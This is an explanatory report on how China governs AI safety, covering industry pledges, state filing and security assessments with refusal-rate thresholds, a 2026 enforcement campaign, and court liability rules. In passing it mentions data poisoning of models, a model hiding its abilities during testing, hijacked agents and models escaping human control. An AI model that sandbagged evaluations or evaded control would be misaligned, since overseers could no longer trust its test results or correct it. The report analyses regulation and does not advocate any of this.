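These tests provide some scrutiny from outside the companies, and the results aren't always flattering. But CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, so customers often can't tell which company has a problem. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round, with certificates afterwards, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. The results also don't show whether a company red-teamed its own model before release, as it promised to do.

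AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul pledge has fulfilled it, and that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments. The DeepSeek claim is doubtful, because Concordia AI describes the 2025 list as the original 17 companies plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and Concordia AI wrote the most detailed Chinese safety plan of that summer. The plan sets red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and self-replicating AI, and the laboratory tested 18 models against the plan's warning signs, while the company pledges contain nothing comparable.

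### Whose policy the pledges are

There are good reasons to treat the pledges as state policy. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AI Industry Alliance. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the pledges particular weight, and that the alliance's earlier work foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. An official of China's planning agency has confirmed that institutions founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". The "we" in the 2025 preamble refers to CnAISDA's members, so research institutions launched the text and companies then signed it.

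The state also has diplomatic reasons to want such a pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. That seems to be working, since China Daily reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by experts from many countries, highlighted the 17 companies' commitments.

The promises can also be read as the companies' own. Both texts describe the commitments as industry self-regulation and contain no penalties. Companies can decline to sign. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model drew much of the attention at the 2026 conference, was not among the 22 signatories of July 2025.

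The first reading explains the wording better, and the second explains the legal position. A company that signed has publicly accepted a state institute's standard, and others can fairly hold it to that standard. But its signature is poor evidence of what it would do without the state's encouragement. In Graylin and colleagues, Graylin reports from conversations in Shanghai that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of following rules and seldom as a research priority of their own. A company's own policy would be easier to recognise if the company published its own thresholds and test results.

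The pledges also represent the position of only part of the state. The industry ministry backs them, while the CAC leads on the binding rules. Companies that sign the pledges must still follow all of those rules.

### The language used abroad and at home

Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes that China's domestic generative AI measures require a provider that finds illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities. The closest passage in the Action Plan says that "we" should promote sharing information about risks and threats. Xi's domestic formula of 2018 puts the Party first in its list of participants, whereas the 2023 Initiative starts with governments, leaves out the Party, and asks everyone to proceed by "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits".

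Part of the difference is that diplomats write for other governments, which would hardly accept the leadership of China's Communist Party. Sovereignty probably matters too. If each state governs the AI companies on its own territory, China can regulate its companies as strictly as it likes without an international text. A detailed global list of company duties would also give foreign governments a standard for judging Chinese companies, and perhaps Chinese regulators.

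SESEC reports that in November 2023, weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, the CAC official Gao Lin proposed at a TC260 event that standards writers use it as a guiding framework. Framework 1.0 later divided much of the work that the Initiative had assigned only to "we" among developers, providers and users.

The CAC issues both binding rules and non-binding proposals. On 17 July 2026, two days after its binding measures on human-like AI took effect, it proposed an international initiative on AI agents at the Shanghai conference. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes the initiative as non-binding. The proposal calls for safeguards in the design, deployment and operation of agents, and invites companies to help develop the standards.

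## How the state checks companies and what it leaves to them

Chinese regulators check an AI service most closely when it first reaches the public and when something visibly goes wrong, and they mostly leave companies to check themselves in between.

### Filing and security assessment

A company that offers AI to the public may have to make two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the generative AI service. Both filings are required for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", as Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* translates the phrase. That covers a news feed or a public chatbot, but presumably not a program that plans delivery routes for one warehouse.

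To file an algorithm, a company uses the CAC's online system to submit details of the service's form and field, the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it. The algorithm provisions require this within ten working days of launch. Under Article 25, the authorities then have 30 working days to respond. They must accept a complete filing, issue a filing number and publish the entry, and they refuse an incomplete one with reasons. As written, the rules don't let officials refuse a filing at this stage because the algorithm is dangerous.

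The filing for generative AI services is stricter in practice. The company applies through its province's cyberspace office, and the CAC expects it to finish before the service opens to the public. An app that only calls on a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration with the local office. The generative AI measures list no grounds for refusal and refer to the algorithm provisions, so a company whose application stalls has little legal text to cite. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, counts 796 services that had completed the national filing by February 2026. The CAC publishes the services that pass but not those it rejects, so it is hard to tell how selective the process is.

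Companies carry out the security assessment themselves or hire another firm to do it. Rules from 2018 require them to send the report to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review it and can inspect the company if the report looks inadequate.

In 2024, TC260 set out what the assessment should contain for generative AI. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to decline. To stop a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive, a further test allows the model to decline no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

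The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in uses that need special care. None of the groups covers a model escaping human control.

### Inspections, summonses and fines

Once a service is running, local cyberspace offices do most of the checking. One of their milder steps is the summons (*yuetan*, 约谈), an interview in which officials tell managers what to correct. In April 2026 regulators found that the video editor Jianying, the companion app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng AI had not properly labelled AI-generated content. The regulators responded with summonses, orders to correct the problem and warnings, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026).

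The algorithm provisions allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), and only when a company refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. The general laws allow much larger fines, such as up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law. For a large company, losing its place in the app stores would probably hurt more than a fine under the algorithm provisions.

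### The 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications

Special campaigns make local offices and platforms look for the same problems at the same time. The CAC launched its main AI campaign on 30 April 2026, with two phases over four months, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The first phase dealt with failures at the source, including data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. The second covered how people use AI. According to the government's English-language site, gov.cn, the campaign also targeted "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values.

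The CAC published results for the first stage in 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and for the second stage in 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). It calls the September figures cumulative, but two are lower than July's, so they presumably cover only the second stage.

| | First stage (July) | Second stage (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Missing filings, weak safety review, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
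| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted on | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Other removals | Over 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets | None reported |

In July the CAC also praised five companies for carrying out their responsibility:

- Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store.
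- Alibaba improved its matching of digital fingerprints and its keyword blocking.
- Zhipu built a review model for several kinds of media, and cross-checks conversations in which the user's intent turns around after several exchanges.
- MiniMax identified and blocked people who used its AI to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek put anomaly detection into its collection and preparation of data, to keep out samples that could covertly manipulate a model.

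Huawei's measure may have the widest effect, because an app store that checks for filings can turn away a developer before any inspector gets involved. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's measures went beyond controlling published content to address cybercrime and model security. But the CAC released no test of how well any of the five measures works.

The totals measure how much officials and platforms did. They don't include the number of services checked, so 14,000 products could be a large or tiny share of the market. The CAC also counts very different violations together, so a model that nobody filed and a chatbot with a pornographic profile picture may each add one to the total. Most of the September examples concern users' accounts, such as those that posted AI rewrites of *Journey to the West* or faked disaster scenes. Readers could not tell from these figures whether a model had hidden its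 abilities during a test, one of the dangers TC260 lists in Framework 3.0.

In July 2026, a research centre led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology started recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will test models with many unusual inputs, under human supervision.

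The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's 2024 list. It may therefore turn the existing filing requirements into a shared test that barely covers extreme dangers. Richard Chen mentions no pass mark or penalty for failing, though the centre wants the platform to support compliance. Companies would also help write a test of their own products.

### When harm occurs

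Courts decide compensation. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), an opinion with 24 articles of guidance for judges on disputes involving AI. The court based it on the Civil Code and other existing laws.

Under Article 3, a victim can win damages only if the company or person responsible was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious the risk was, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. Safety work can therefore help a company in court, even if no regulator required it.

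Article 7 lets a generative AI provider wait for a complaint before acting. If a chatbot's answer damages someone's reputation or privacy, the victim notifies the provider with some evidence, and the provider becomes liable if it doesn't act in time. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot predict every prompt and courts cannot require them to screen every output in advance. A user who deliberately provokes the harmful answer is also liable.

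This is more lenient than the CAC's generative AI measures, which treat the provider as the producer of the chatbot's answers. The court treats the provider more like a platform that hosts other people's posts. *People's Court Daily*, the court's newspaper, confirms that judges can apply the "safe harbour" rule for platforms by analogy. A company that promptly removes a defamatory answer could therefore owe the victim nothing, even if the CAC penalizes the company.

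Courts can order an AI provider to act before a full trial if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, for example by stopping the spread of a pornographic deepfake. The court also made some copyright claims easier to prove. According to *China Youth Daily*, the copyright owner must first show that the AI produced the content and that it closely resembles the original. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model works. The court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is itself unlawful.

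Companies can face stricter liability when AI is part of a physical product. In *Legal Daily*, the legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains that self-driving cars come under product liability because they can directly injure people and damage property. Judges then ask whether the product was defective, considering how much it learns by itself and how much control the user had. If a car only assists its driver, the driver, manufacturer and seller may share the damages. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University says in 杭州网 that each pays according to their responsibility, or an equal share if a court can't separate their contributions.

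A court can also find developers of open-source software not liable if they supplied code modules free of charge and publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks. Shen's reason is that such developers can't control what others later do with their work. This defence could protect the developer in the earlier invoice agent example if it had disclosed how easily others could hijack the model, but it isn't clear that a model's weights count as a "code module".

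The court's judicial committee sounded tougher on developers than the rules it approved are. *People's Court Daily* reports that the committee wanted judges to curb developers' "impulse for profit" and make developers take more responsibility for safety. But the fault standard and the open-source defence both favour developers, and Shen says the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back the industry.

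The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, wants its own rules to say that AI companies that take precautions could face less liability. On 26 November 2026 it published a draft of twelve measures for public comment, Xinhua reports. Under the draft, AI companies should take "reasonable and necessary" measures against output that is illegal, infringes others' rights or goes against mainstream values. They should also have an emergency procedure and a channel for complaints. According to the business outlet Yicai, a company that has done this and followed laws and administrative regulations could cite that as a factual basis for reducing or removing its liability. A company that hasn't would be liable for the damage.

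The draft would give companies a reason to keep good records of their safety work, but it wouldn't guarantee immunity, and judges would still decide each case. Its value to victims depends on how much "reasonable and necessary" requires. If a keyword filter and a complaints button are enough, a company could escape liability with little effort.

### How much companies decide

Scholars disagree about how much room these controls leave companies. Some of the rules resemble "meta-regulation", in which the state obliges companies to regulate themselves and then checks how well they do it. Under this approach, a regulator would ask a company to identify its own risks, design controls and show that they work, rather than give it a list of words to block. Article 7 of the algorithm provisions fits fairly well, since it leaves the design of the required safety systems to the provider.

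In *Meta-Regulation*, Dong and Chen (2024) present meta-regulation as an "ideal alternative" to China's existing model, which they call "primary responsibility". They say the existing model concentrates on constraining the companies that provide generative AI services. Their proposal makes sense only if China has not already adopted meta-regulation, so the paper better supports the view that companies have limited discretion.

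The measures on human-like AI also support that view. A blog at the University of Cologne describes a duty to respond in stages to users in distress. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If the user talks about suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact someone. The regulator has designed part of the product here, and the filing and the thresholds for refusing questions are similarly specific. A campaign can also suddenly change what a company has to work on that month.

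Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag*, go further and read the generative AI measures as a political decision to slow the technology down. Mills' count of 796 filed services makes it harder to believe that the technology actually slowed down, although the count is compatible with a slow start in 2023.

The political scientist Xuechen Chen argues that talk of purely top-down control is a "stereotypical narrative". In Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds* (2026), Chen points to traditional values and to companies that police their content to keep customers. The wish to keep customers plausibly leads companies to address harms that customers notice, such as abusive or obscene answers, but it gives them less reason to look for dangerous abilities that ordinary customers would never see.

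How much a company can decide for itself therefore depends heavily on the risk. It has little choice about banned political content, labels or filing, but much more about how to test a model for dangers that the authorities have described only in guidance.

### What the binding rules leave out

Research is the largest gap in the state's checks. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) notes that the generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to research and development or to uses within companies and industries that don't directly serve the public. A laboratory can train a powerful model, and a bank can use one internally to assess loans, without filing under these measures. Both must still follow the general laws on data, cybersecurity and personal information.

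Since December 2023, national measures on ethics review have also required outside experts to review some research projects a second time, including those on highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger safety or health. This could catch a reckless project, but an ethics committee reviews the research plan and does not necessarily test what the finished model can do.

None of the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI requires a company to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. They also don't set a level of model capability at which a company must halt a release. The crisis duties in the measures on human-like AI are meant to protect individual users.

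The authorities could still stop a dangerous release by holding up a filing, having an app removed from stores or, under the generative AI measures, ordering a company to suspend its service. But they would first have to know about the danger, and the tests for filing mostly cover other things. A company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to file it, and largely decides for itself whether to continue.
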